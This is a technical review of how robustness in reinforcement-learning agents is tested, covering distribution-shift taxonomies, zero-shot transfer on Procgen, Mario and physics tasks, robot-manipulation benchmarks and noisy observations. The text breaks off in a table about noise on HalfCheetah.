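# Testing the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents: unseen tasks, noisy observations and shifted distributions

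## Policies, environments and what can change between training and testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Much research has scored agents only in the environment they trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points this out for the popular Atari games and MuJoCo robot simulations. A robustness test scores the agent again after a change, such as a new game level, an error in the sensor readings or a slippery floor. Researchers often report the result as a percentage of the old score. Interpreting that percentage requires terms for the different kinds of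 change, because a faulty sensor and a slippery floor put different demands on an agent.

### A walking robot

One example of an environment is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot in the Gymnasium library. At every time step the simulation has a *state*, which here consists of the positions and velocities of the robot's torso and joints. The agent receives an *observation* of that state, made up of 17 numbers, and returns an *action*, made up of six numbers between −1 and 1. The simulator then computes the next state and the reward. An *episode* ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the robot falls. By default, Gymnasium counts the robot as fallen when its torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 or its torso's angle leaves the range from −1 to 1. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Walker2D*, a version of the task with two separate rewards, uses the same observation and action formats.

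*WestWorld* (2026), a paper on predictive models of robot motion, lists three terms in the reward for each step: a bonus of 1 for staying up, a term for forward progress, and a deduction for large control inputs. In the documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, the deduction is 0.001 times the sum of the squared action values. If the robot walks at 3 metres per second, progress counts at full weight and all six action values are at their limit, each step earns 1 + 3 − 0.006 = 3.994. A 1,000-step episode without a fall then earns a total reward, called the *return*, of 3,994.

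A robot that stands still for the whole episode earns 1,000, while one that walks at 3 metres per second and falls after 200 steps earns only about 800. Scores also depend on the reward weights. *WestWorld* weights forward progress at 0.5, which would reduce the score for the full walk to about 2,500, so two Walker2d scores are comparable only if the reward settings match. Some authors also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the return for standing still falls from 1,000 to about 100.

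A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, usually a trained neural network. $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ given observation $o$.

### Three decision processes

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process. Kirk and colleagues write it as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$, where $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of possible actions, $R$ the reward function, $T$ the transition function and $p$ the distribution of starting states. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return from starting states drawn from $p$.

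In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the policy receives observations instead of the state. The tuple also includes a set of observations and a function from states to observations. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) uses a similar walker that the agent perceives only through 64 × 64 pixel colour images, and treats the problem as generally partially observed. A single frame shows where the legs are but not how fast they swing, so a policy needs several frames or a memory to recover the information in the 17 numbers.

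Most generalisation tests are based on the *contextual* Markov decision process, a collection of environments in which a *context* $c$ selects one environment for each episode. For the robot, $c$ might be a friction coefficient and a torso mass; in a game with generated levels, it is the level's seed. In the version that Kirk and colleagues adopt, the context can set the starting states, the dynamics, the observation function and the reward, but not the set of actions. They define the full state as a pair $(s, c)$, and the transition function never changes $c$ within an episode. A policy that does not receive $c$ therefore faces a partially observed problem even if the robot's joint sensors are perfect, because it has to infer properties such as the floor's friction from how the robot moves.

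### Five parts that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction and split its probability into factors:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

From left to right, the factors correspond to the state, the observation of it, the action, the next state and the reward. The observation does not appear in the last two factors because it affects the next state and reward only through the action. The first factor counts separately only at the start of an episode, because each later step takes its state from the step before.

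Each factor has its own generating rule, and on this definition a distribution shift is a difference in at least one of those rules between two conditions. Variation between episodes is not enough. If random gusts push the robot during training and gusts of the same kind, strength and frequency push it during testing, the episodes differ but the distribution has not shifted. It would shift if the test gusts were stronger. Changes in behaviour that come from ordinary learning are not distribution shifts either.

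For each part, the table gives one change to the robot and the change Wibowo and colleagues made in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles.

| Part | Factor | Change to the walking robot | Change in the grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | The robot starts tilted instead of almost upright | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
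| Observation mechanism | $p(o \mid s)$ | Random errors enter the joint readings | The agent's field of view slips by one cell along both axes |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | The floor loses half its friction | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ | Running earns the reward in place of walking | Rewards for a move, a collision and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 |
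| Execution of the policy | $p(a \mid s, o)$ | The robot's chip rounds the network's numbers more coarsely | The agent picks actions from rounded network outputs |

Execution is the least familiar of the things that can change. Wibowo and colleagues separate a policy's trained parameters from the conditions under which they run, such as numerical precision, pruning (removing some of the network's connections) or hardware. If these conditions change, the same parameters can produce different actions from the same observation.

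An unseen task with a different reward is a fair test only if the policy has some way to identify the task. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) uses one walker body with four tasks, stand, walk, run and flip, which differ only in what earns reward. A policy that has finished training and has no input for the task will behave as before when the reward changes. Its score may collapse, but that score measures only how well the old behaviour suits the new task. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues note that the policy often needs some indication of the goal when the reward varies.

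A tester may not be able to tell from the agent's records which part has changed, or whether any has. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and whose camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although two of the five parts have changed. The mirrored picture can reveal the change only when the agent moves. The five-part scheme therefore works for experiments in which the tester made the change and can name it. Diagnosing an unknown change from data is a separate problem, which Wibowo and colleagues leave open.

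Under this scheme, the three usual kinds of robustness test differ in scope. Noisy observations involve only the observation mechanism. Unseen levels and tasks are new contexts, and a context can change four of the parts at once. A new game level usually has a different layout and appearance, while a new task has a different reward. "Distribution shift" is the broadest term and, strictly speaking, covers the other two, but in practice it often refers to changes in physics or appearance.

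Existing benchmarks cover the parts unevenly. The survey by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues lists 55 environments suitable for generalisation tests and sorts them by what varies. Starting states vary in 42 of them, observations in 29, rewards in 20 and dynamics in 19. Only one environment varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. They attribute this to engineering effort, since rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable parameters. The list has no column for the execution of the policy.

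### Why the same change gets different labels

Suppose a policy works from camera images, and the wall behind the robot is grey in training but red in the test. Wibowo and colleagues count this as a change of initial states, because the simulator sets the wall's colour at the start of an episode. They count a background or lamp that moves during the episode as a change of dynamics. Only a change to the camera's position or field of view counts as a change of observation.

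Most other authors divide these changes differently. Kirk and colleagues classify the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark that changes object colours and camera angle, as varying in observation only. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) assigns backgrounds, lighting and even the agent's own appearance to the observation mechanism. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) averages over seven types of "visual distractions", including changes of background, lighting and camera. That average combines three parts of the five-part scheme.

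Both sides are right, but they define the state differently. If the state includes the colour of the wall, a red wall is a different state and the camera works as before. If the state includes only what matters for control, it leaves out the wall's colour, and the same state now produces a different image.

Cherepanov and colleagues take the second view and get a theorem from it. Let $\xi$ stand for the visual settings and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the images they produce. For a policy without memory, one can average over the images and obtain the policy as it looks from the underlying state:

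$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s)$$

The return of the original policy under the settings $\xi$ equals the return of $\pi_\xi$ in the unaltered control problem. For example, suppose that in one state the robot is leaning forward and should step. In training, this state always produces the same image, and the policy steps 90% of the time. Under new lighting, half of the images look different, and the policy steps only 30% of the time when it sees those. The overall probability of a step in this state therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This has the same effect on the return as keeping the original lighting and changing the policy so that it steps with probability 0.6 in this state.

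One drawback of the first view is that it counts both a film playing on the back wall and ice on the floor as changes of "dynamics", although only the ice affects the robot's body. It also changes what a review of the literature appears to show. Wibowo and colleagues sort eleven published studies and find none that tests a change of observation, but one of the eleven changes background colours in two visual tasks, which Cherepanov and colleagues would have called a change of observation.

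Noise on the actions is a similar borderline case. Wibowo and colleagues define the action as the number the policy outputs, before noise is added, so they count the noise as part of the dynamics. Someone who defines the action as the torque that reaches the joint would count it as part of the policy's execution. Readers therefore cannot reproduce a test or compare it with another from a label like "dynamics shift" alone, but they can from the *shift protocol*, a full specification of what changed, by how much, when, and what the agent had encountered in training.

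### Frozen policies and agents that go on learning

The timing of a change matters as much as its location. In some experiments, the tester changes the environment after training has ended and keeps the policy's parameters fixed. *Zero-shot transfer* tests a policy this way in contexts it did not train on. In other experiments, the environment changes while the agent is still learning, and the tester measures how far performance drops and how quickly it recovers. Researchers usually call this kind of environment non-stationary. Some studies test both kinds of change.

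A policy with frozen parameters can still adapt during testing if it has memory. For example, it can detect in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and shorten its stride. Kirk and colleagues allow this as long as it happens within a single episode. Wibowo and colleagues also accept, as a training-to-test comparison, an experiment in which the agent keeps its memory across several episodes in the same unfamiliar maze. Scores from the two arrangements are not comparable, because the second lets the agent practise in the maze during earlier episodes.

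Wibowo and colleagues tested grid-world agents that kept learning after their environment changed. They trained the standard algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO for 400 episodes, changed one of the five parts after episode 250, and repeated each experiment five times. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.958 over the last 50 episodes before the change to 0.804 over the 150 episodes after it, but recovered to 0.912 by the end. PPO's fell from 0.734 to 0.458 and finished at 0.404. With the slipped field of view, PPO did better than DQN, rising slightly from 0.733 to 0.756 while DQN fell from 0.958 to 0.440.

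PPO was still improving when the view slipped, so its rise afterwards does not show that the slip was harmless. Its unshifted control runs did better over the same episodes. When an agent is still learning, a before-and-after comparison mixes the damage from a change with whatever the agent would have learned anyway, so the experiment needs a control run without the change.

These experiments also cannot replace a frozen test. Wibowo and colleagues report a combined "shift adaptation score" for recovery and an immediate effect, which is the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it. Each measurement is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single new episode can move it by at most 0.02. The largest immediate drop in their results is 0.020, the most that could have been recorded however badly the agent failed. Measuring how the policy of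 episode 250 copes with moving obstacles would require stopping its training there and running it for many episodes among them.

### Average, named change and worst case

Even with a frozen policy and a well-specified change, "robustness" can mean three different things. If $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, robustness can mean the average return over a distribution of contexts, $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}[J(\pi, c)]$; the return under one named change, $J(\pi, c^*)$; or the lowest return within a permitted set of changes, $\min_{c \in U} J(\pi, c)$.

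Invented returns for two walking policies on three floors show how far the answers can diverge.

| | Dry | Damp | Icy | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 90%, 9%, 1% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 2,800 | 3,932 | 800 |
| Policy B | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,700 | 2,867 | 2,988 | 2,700 |

Policy A does better on the damp floor, but policy B does far better in the worst case. Either can do better on average, depending on how much ice the tester chooses to include in the distribution. Published averages also depend on such choices. Park and colleagues report a mean return of 777.6 for their method on six simulated control tasks, against 752.0 for the next best method. These means cover all tasks, types of visual change and levels of difficulty, so the method could lead by 3.4% overall and still do worse on camera changes. A reader who cares about camera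 changes needs the scores for those alone.

The field of robust reinforcement learning trains policies against the worst case, meaning the least favourable environment in a given set. Worst-case performance is harder to measure than average performance. If a tester tries twenty values of friction and reports the lowest score, the true minimum over the whole range may lie between two of them, so the reported figure is at best an upper bound. Searching for the worst case is harder still with observation errors, because the error can be different at every step. The minimum is also taken over expected returns, so a walking robot's policy may have a respectable worst case across a set of floors and still fall over in one episode out of fifty on each of them.

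### "Distribution shift" in offline reinforcement learning

The term "distribution shift" has another meaning in offline reinforcement learning, which causes confusion. There, the agent does not act during training and learns from a fixed dataset that some other policy recorded. The term refers to the mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy visits. Suppose the recordings show the robot walking cautiously, and the learned policy tries to run. It soon reaches postures that the dataset hardly contains, where its estimates of what will happen are little better than guesses.

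The environment, including the floor, the sensors and the reward, is the same here as in the recordings. The gap arises because the learned policy behaves differently from the one that collected the data, so Wibowo and colleagues leave it out of their five parts. The two problems can occur together, for instance when a policy learned from recordings on a dry floor has to walk on ice. A tester can tell them apart by first scoring the learned policy on the dry floor, where a poor score cannot be due to the ice.

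## Testing on unseen levels and tasks

A policy that plays all its training levels well may have learned the game, or only those levels. To find out, a tester freezes the policy and runs it on levels it never trained on. This test of zero-shot transfer also works for a walking robot with a heavier torso or a robot arm given a new instruction, but the meaning of a good score depends on what was new in the test.

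### From a set of contexts to a score

The tester starts by defining the context set, which contains every level, parameter setting or task that could come up. One part of it becomes the training set and another the test set, $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent trains on the training set alone, for a fixed number of steps. The tester then freezes the policy, runs it for many episodes in test contexts and averages the returns. Kirk and colleagues define the quantity that this average estimates as the expected return over test contexts:

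$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \sum_{c \in C_{\text{test}}} p_{\text{test}}(c)\, J(\pi, c), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(c) = \frac{p(c)}{\sum_{c' \in C_{\text{test}}} p(c')}$$

As before, $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return in context $c$, and $p(c)$ is the probability of that context in the full set. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 within the test set. Suppose the tester holds out two levels with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights in the test are 2/3 and 1/3, so a policy with expected returns of 6 and 3 on them scores 5.

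This formula does not include the training score. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the generalisation gap (the training score minus the test score) only as a supplement.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a widely used set of 16 simple video games for testing agents on unseen levels. A program builds each level from a number called the seed, which determines the layout, the artwork and the placement of enemies and objects. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. In CoinRun, it has to get past saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin. In Heist, it searches a maze for coloured keys that open the locks around a gem.

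In the easy setting, the agent trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, and the tester runs it on the full distribution of levels. This distribution includes the 200 training levels, but the generator can produce so many levels that a test episode will almost never use one of them. The hard setting uses 500 training levels and 200 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that each game takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor in the easy setting and 24 in the hard one.

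Later studies often change part of this setup. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes the training levels from the test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) does the same by training on levels 0 to 199 and testing from level 200 onwards. Excluding the training levels hardly affects the score, but changing the amount of training can. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 500 hard levels for 50 million steps, a quarter of the recommended number. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained most agents for only 8 million steps on easy levels and tested them on a fixed set of 100 others. A Procgen test score should therefore be reported with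 its difficulty setting, number of training levels and number of training steps.

The tester also has to decide which version of the policy to freeze. Keshari examined the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which tested on held-out levels. Six of those eleven reported a running average of test episodes collected while training continued. Such an average mixes results from several versions of the policy, so it does not exactly measure the performance of any one version.

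Scores also depend on how the frozen policy picks its actions. The tester can either sample each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Keshari's runs on the game Miner, the same trained policies averaged 5.93 on held-out levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with the most probable action, below the 1.17 from uniformly random play. In the game FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.79 against 22.89, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. All eleven projects sampled actions for the main type of agent Keshari examined, but nine of them had no explicit setting for this where the evaluation ran.

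### How many training levels a policy needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 hard levels, with 200 million steps for each agent. Agents with small training sets nearly always scored much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They chose 500 levels for the standard test because generalisation begins near that point. A low score on the test therefore partly reflects how few levels the agent had. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

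Cobbe and colleagues also tried training agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent advanced when it completed a level, and the episode ended when it failed. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general about the game. This matters for older results because training on Atari games follows roughly the same pattern.

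More recently, *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) trained three types of Super Mario Bros. agent on up to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All three earned reward for progress and for winning. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "killer" earned a bonus for defeating enemies, and the "collector" earned one for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the share of test levels won.

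| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The first tenfold increase in training levels helped every agent greatly. Beyond 10,000 levels, the runner stopped improving, the collector kept improving and the killer got worse. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer may have needed more practice per level, since every agent trained for the same total number of steps. They varied the number of levels but did not measure how different the levels were, so the table cannot show whether 1,000 carefully varied levels would work as well as 10,000 similar ones.

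Arimura and colleagues also used a lenient measure of win rate, counting a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. An agent with a 15% chance of winning each attempt would win $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or 80%, of levels. The collector's 85.5% could correspond to a single-attempt win rate as low as 18%, if all levels were equally hard for it, or as high as 85.5%, if it always won some levels and always lost the rest.

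Training longer on the same levels does not make up for having too few levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 Heist levels for 25 million steps, and they averaged 6.94 on those levels and 3.00 on held-out ones. The reward for an episode is either 10 or 0, so the agents stole the gem in about 69% of attempts on the training levels and 30% on the new ones. Random play succeeded in about 32% of attempts on the new levels, so what the agents learned did not measurably help them there. Keshari's study has a single author and used modest computing resources, but the Heist curve published by Cobbe and colleagues also ends near the score for random play.

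### Random seeds and adjustable settings

In the Procgen and Mario tests, the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels. A drop in score therefore shows that the policy relied on peculiarities of its training levels, a form of partial memorisation. It does not show which peculiarities, because a new seed changes the layout, artwork and enemies all at once. Kirk and colleagues point out that, with seeds alone, a tester can meaningfully vary only the number of training levels. If the agent trains on nearly all seeds and the tester holds out a few, they consider that the test checks for little beyond memorisation. Training on only 200 levels makes the test more demanding, since the policy must learn general skills from few examples, but the result is still one overall score.

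An environment with adjustable settings allows more precise conclusions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1, so the agent never encounters low friction and low gravity together.

| Friction | Gravity | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
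| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation: this combination lies within the training conditions |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation: each value is familiar, but the pair is new |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation: friction is below anything in training |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation: both values are above anything in training |

A policy that works with the combination 0.7 and 1 but fails at 0.5 and 0.5 can handle each change alone but not both together, which tests with random seeds could not have shown.

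Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation as covering the convex hull of the training contexts, meaning every weighted average of them. This doesn't fit their example, because they list the pair 0.5 and 0.5 as combinatorial, but friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 throughout the hull. The definition "familiar values in an unfamiliar combination" does fit the example.

They expect interpolation along a numerical scale to be easiest, followed by new combinations involving familiar categories, such as colour schemes, then extrapolation along a scale, and finally an entirely new category. They see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to extrapolate correctly without prior knowledge or some way to adapt. To get both variety and control, they recommend environments in which the tester sets the main factors and a generator fills in the details.

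### The default, random and extreme environments

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports an early large experiment with adjustable physics. It uses three versions of each of six control tasks, which range from balancing a pole on a cart to walking with a simulated half-cheetah. The default version (D) keeps the physical parameters fixed. The random version (R) draws each parameter from a range around its default at the start of every episode. The extreme version (E) draws each one from two intervals, one on each side of that range. For the half-cheetah, joint friction is 0.8 in D, between 0.5 and 1.1 in R, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in E.

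They trained agents on each version and tested them on all three. A new torso weight changes the energy the robot uses, and with it the reward, so they measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. They reduced the results to three numbers:

- *Default* is the success rate after training and testing on D.
- *Interpolation* is the success rate after training and testing on R.
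- *Extrapolation* is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on D and testing on R, training on D and testing on E, and training on R and testing on E.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three success rates, so one low rate lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary average. Success rates of 70%, 50% and 20% give a geometric mean of 41% and an ordinary average of 47%. If any of the three rates is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

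Packer and colleagues compared the standard algorithms A2C and PPO with two schemes designed for changing environments. EPOpt trains on the episodes with the lowest returns, to make the policy robust in bad conditions. RL² gives the policy a memory that spans several episodes, so it can identify its current environment. Both schemes build on a standard algorithm, so Packer and colleagues tested each with A2C and with PPO. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks. The RL² results come from a recurrent network, which has memory, and the other results come from a plain feed-forward network.

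| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

They concluded that plain algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised schemes, but the table supports a narrower claim. EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on both measures of generalisation, and no method interpolated better. EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn even the default tasks, so its low scores elsewhere are weak evidence of poor generalisation. RL² also trained poorly. When it was trained with PPO, the recurrent network was part of the problem, because plain PPO with a recurrent network reached only 26.5% on the default tasks.

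The averages cover tasks with very different results. A2C balanced the pole in 100% of episodes in the interpolation test and scored 93.6% for extrapolation. PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 85.5% on the default version to 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand to make an agent trained on D struggle in R and fail in E, so the size of these drops depends partly on their choice. In E, every parameter is outside its R range at once, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether weight or friction caused a failure.

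Later research has not supported the finding as a general rule. The survey by Kirk and colleagues lists five methods that improved results on CoinRun or the whole of Procgen by altering or mixing the training data. It also describes PAIRED, an algorithm that designs its own training levels, which did better on unseen mazes than training on randomly drawn ones. These results come from games and mazes, not from the six physics tasks, so they narrow the older finding but do not overturn it. Training on randomly varied environments, which Packer and colleagues treated as the plain approach, is now called *domain randomisation* and counts as a generalisation method in its own right.

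### What "unseen" can mean

The word "unseen" covers at least four kinds of novelty, and they demand different things from a policy.

| What is new | Example | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A Mario level from a new seed | Use familiar moves in a new layout |
| Physical parameter | Joint friction of 0.3 after training on 0.5 to 1.1 | Apply different forces to get the same movement |
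| Object | A mug with an unfamiliar shape | Recognise it and find a way to grip it |
| Goal | "Put the bottle in the drawer" after training on other instructions | Identify the new goal and combine known skills to reach it |

The states that the policy meets during the test can also be reachable or unreachable. A test state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions could have led to it from a starting state in training. Suppose an agent always starts on the left side of a maze in training and on the right side of the same maze in the test. The right side is reachable, because the agent could have walked there during training. If the test uses a different maze, its corridors are *unreachable*, because no actions in training could have led to them.

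This affects how to interpret a failure. If the agent fails on the right side of the familiar maze, it may not have explored enough, and more exploration there could solve the problem. If it fails in a new maze, more exploration of the old one may not help, as the Heist results suggest. In the fixed-order experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, an agent could reach the thirtieth level only by completing the 29 before it, so in practice it almost never did.

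Whether a state counts as reachable depends on how one defines the state. If the state includes the context, as in the definition by Kirk and colleagues, every state in a held-out context is unreachable, even if the maze is the same and only the starting point differs. The distinction between reachable and unreachable states is useful only if the state leaves out labels that do not affect what happens next, such as the seed, and keeps variables that do, such as friction. A robot may have taken the same posture hundreds of times in training, but if the floor was never slippery, it could not have reached the state of holding that posture on a slippery floor.

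### Zero-shot learning with a new reward

The phrase "zero-shot reinforcement learning" has a second meaning, in which only the reward is new. The agent first trains without reward, from its own exploration or from recordings. The tester then supplies a reward function, and the agent has to produce a suitable policy without further training.

One way to do this is with *successor features*. The designer or the training process chooses a set of features $\phi(s)$ that describe a state, such as the robot's speed and the height of its torso. For each of many possible policies, the agent learns $\psi^\pi(s)$, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w$, the expected return is

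$$\psi^\pi(s) \cdot w$$

The features' totals do not depend on the reward, so the agent can learn them in advance. Once it is given a reward, it only has to estimate the weights $w$ from some example states and choose the policy with the highest weighted total. Suppose walking collects 300 for speed and 120 for height, while standing collects 0 and 130. If the reward is for speed alone, the weights are (1, 0) and the agent chooses walking, by 300 to 0; if it is for height alone, the weights are (0, 1) and the agent chooses standing, by 130 to 120.

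The walker with four tasks from the previous section is this type of test. Only its reward changes, so a high score is no evidence that the agent could walk on ice. Similarly, a high Procgen score is no evidence that an agent could pursue a different reward.

### LIBERO-Pro: kinds of change in robot manipulation

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Policies for it usually learn from recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, but testing them raises the same questions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) introduced a modified version of LIBERO and argued that success rates above 90% on the original mostly reflect memorised responses.

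*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official protocol, which has four groups of ten tasks and changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, or the task itself. The robot attempts each task 20 times under each kind of change, so each percentage reported for a group under one kind of change is based on 200 episodes. The success rate for a single task can vary only in steps of five percentage points.

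*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both changed positions and changed tasks. Its system, also called ASPIRE, uses a language model to write a control program for the robot, run it and repair the errors. The paper compares this system with trained robot policies, including π0.5, which coped with some changes of position better than two similar policies but mostly failed when the task changed. In a zero-shot test on the group with the longest tasks, ASPIRE instead did better after changes of task (38% success) than after changes of position (23%). Which kind of change is harder therefore depends on the system.

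Results for single tasks vary even more. Lu and colleagues ran ASPIRE with the language model Claude Opus 5 on the same group of long tasks, this time letting it practise. They then chose five low-scoring tasks for further debugging and tested the revised programs on the same 50 layouts per task.

| Change | Task | First result | After further debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Put soup and sauce in the basket | 74% | 94% |
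| Position | Put the bowl in the drawer and close it | 0% | 52% |
| Position | Put the mug in the microwave and close it | 0% | 0% |
| Task | Put the bottle in the drawer and close it | 0% | 72% |
| Task | Put the red mug on the plate and the pudding to its right | 78% | 86% |
| | Average of all 20 tasks | 74.6% | 82.2% |

The other fifteen tasks averaged 89% throughout. The first overall average of 74.6% therefore combines mostly good results with three complete failures, and no task scored exactly that.

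With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% over 80 tasks. An average that high is possible even if one task always fails, because 79 perfect tasks and one complete failure give 98.75%. On one task, sliding a book under a low shelf, Lu and colleagues report 68% success with a program that knocked the book flat and pushed it. Programs from two older models never or almost never succeeded at this task.

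Most of these figures measure success on new layouts of a task that the system has practised. For each changed task, ASPIRE debugged its program on a separate set of layouts and then tested it on 50 others. Only the zero-shot test used tasks that ASPIRE had not practised. It could use skills from 90 other tasks but had one attempt at writing each program, with no debugging, and it averaged 31%. That test also used an older, weaker language model, so the gap between 31% and 99% reflects both the model and the lack of practice.

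### When the test contexts are not really unseen

Overlap between training and test contexts raises the score. The overlap is negligible in Procgen, but it matters when the context set is small. Suppose an environment has 1,000 levels, an agent trains on 200 of them and the tester runs it on all 1,000. If it wins 90% of the training levels and 40% of the others, its score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%, ten points higher than its score on unseen levels. Levels can also overlap when their seeds differ. Procgen's Maze game includes mazes as small as 3 × 3, which allow only a few layouts, so two seeds can produce the same maze with different artwork. A tester can check for this by comparing the generated levels instead of their seeds.

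A researcher can also leak information from the test contexts without training on them. Reinforcement-learning algorithms have *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which the researcher sets before training. Suppose twenty settings all have a true success rate of 60%, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of the twenty measured scores will be about 65.6% on average. If the researcher chooses the setting by its test score and then reports that score, the extra 5.6 points come from measurement error. The same happens when a researcher saves the policy at several points in training and reports whichever version does best in the test.

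The remedy is a third set of contexts, used only for such choices. Packer and colleagues avoided the problem in their extrapolation tests by choosing hyperparameters on the training version of the environment. For an agent trained on R and tested on E, they chose hyperparameters that worked well on R, without using the extreme conditions in E.

A policy with memory may adapt within an episode, but the tester has to clear its memory before the next one, or the policy starts with knowledge of the test context. Packer and colleagues deliberately let RL² keep its memory across two episodes in each test environment and counted only the second. They considered the comparison fair because policies without such memory would do equally well in either episode. This is a reasonable way to measure how quickly an agent adapts, but the counted episode is no longer zero-shot.

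## Testing with noisy observations

A policy that copes with unseen levels can still fail because a sensor is slightly wrong. To check for this, a tester freezes the policy and adds an error to each observation before the policy receives it. The policy acts on the false reading, but the simulator computes the next state and the reward from the true state. If an error makes a robot lean too far, its next reading combines that posture with a new error, so the effects of the errors can build up over an episode.

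### PPO on the half-cheetah

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. In one experiment, they used the algorithm PPO to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward, without noise. They then tested it with Gaussian noise (random errors from a bell-shaped distribution, here centred on zero) added to either the observations or the actions. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns, shown here with the percentage of the noise-free return that remained.

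| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise on observations | Noise on actions |
|---|---|---|
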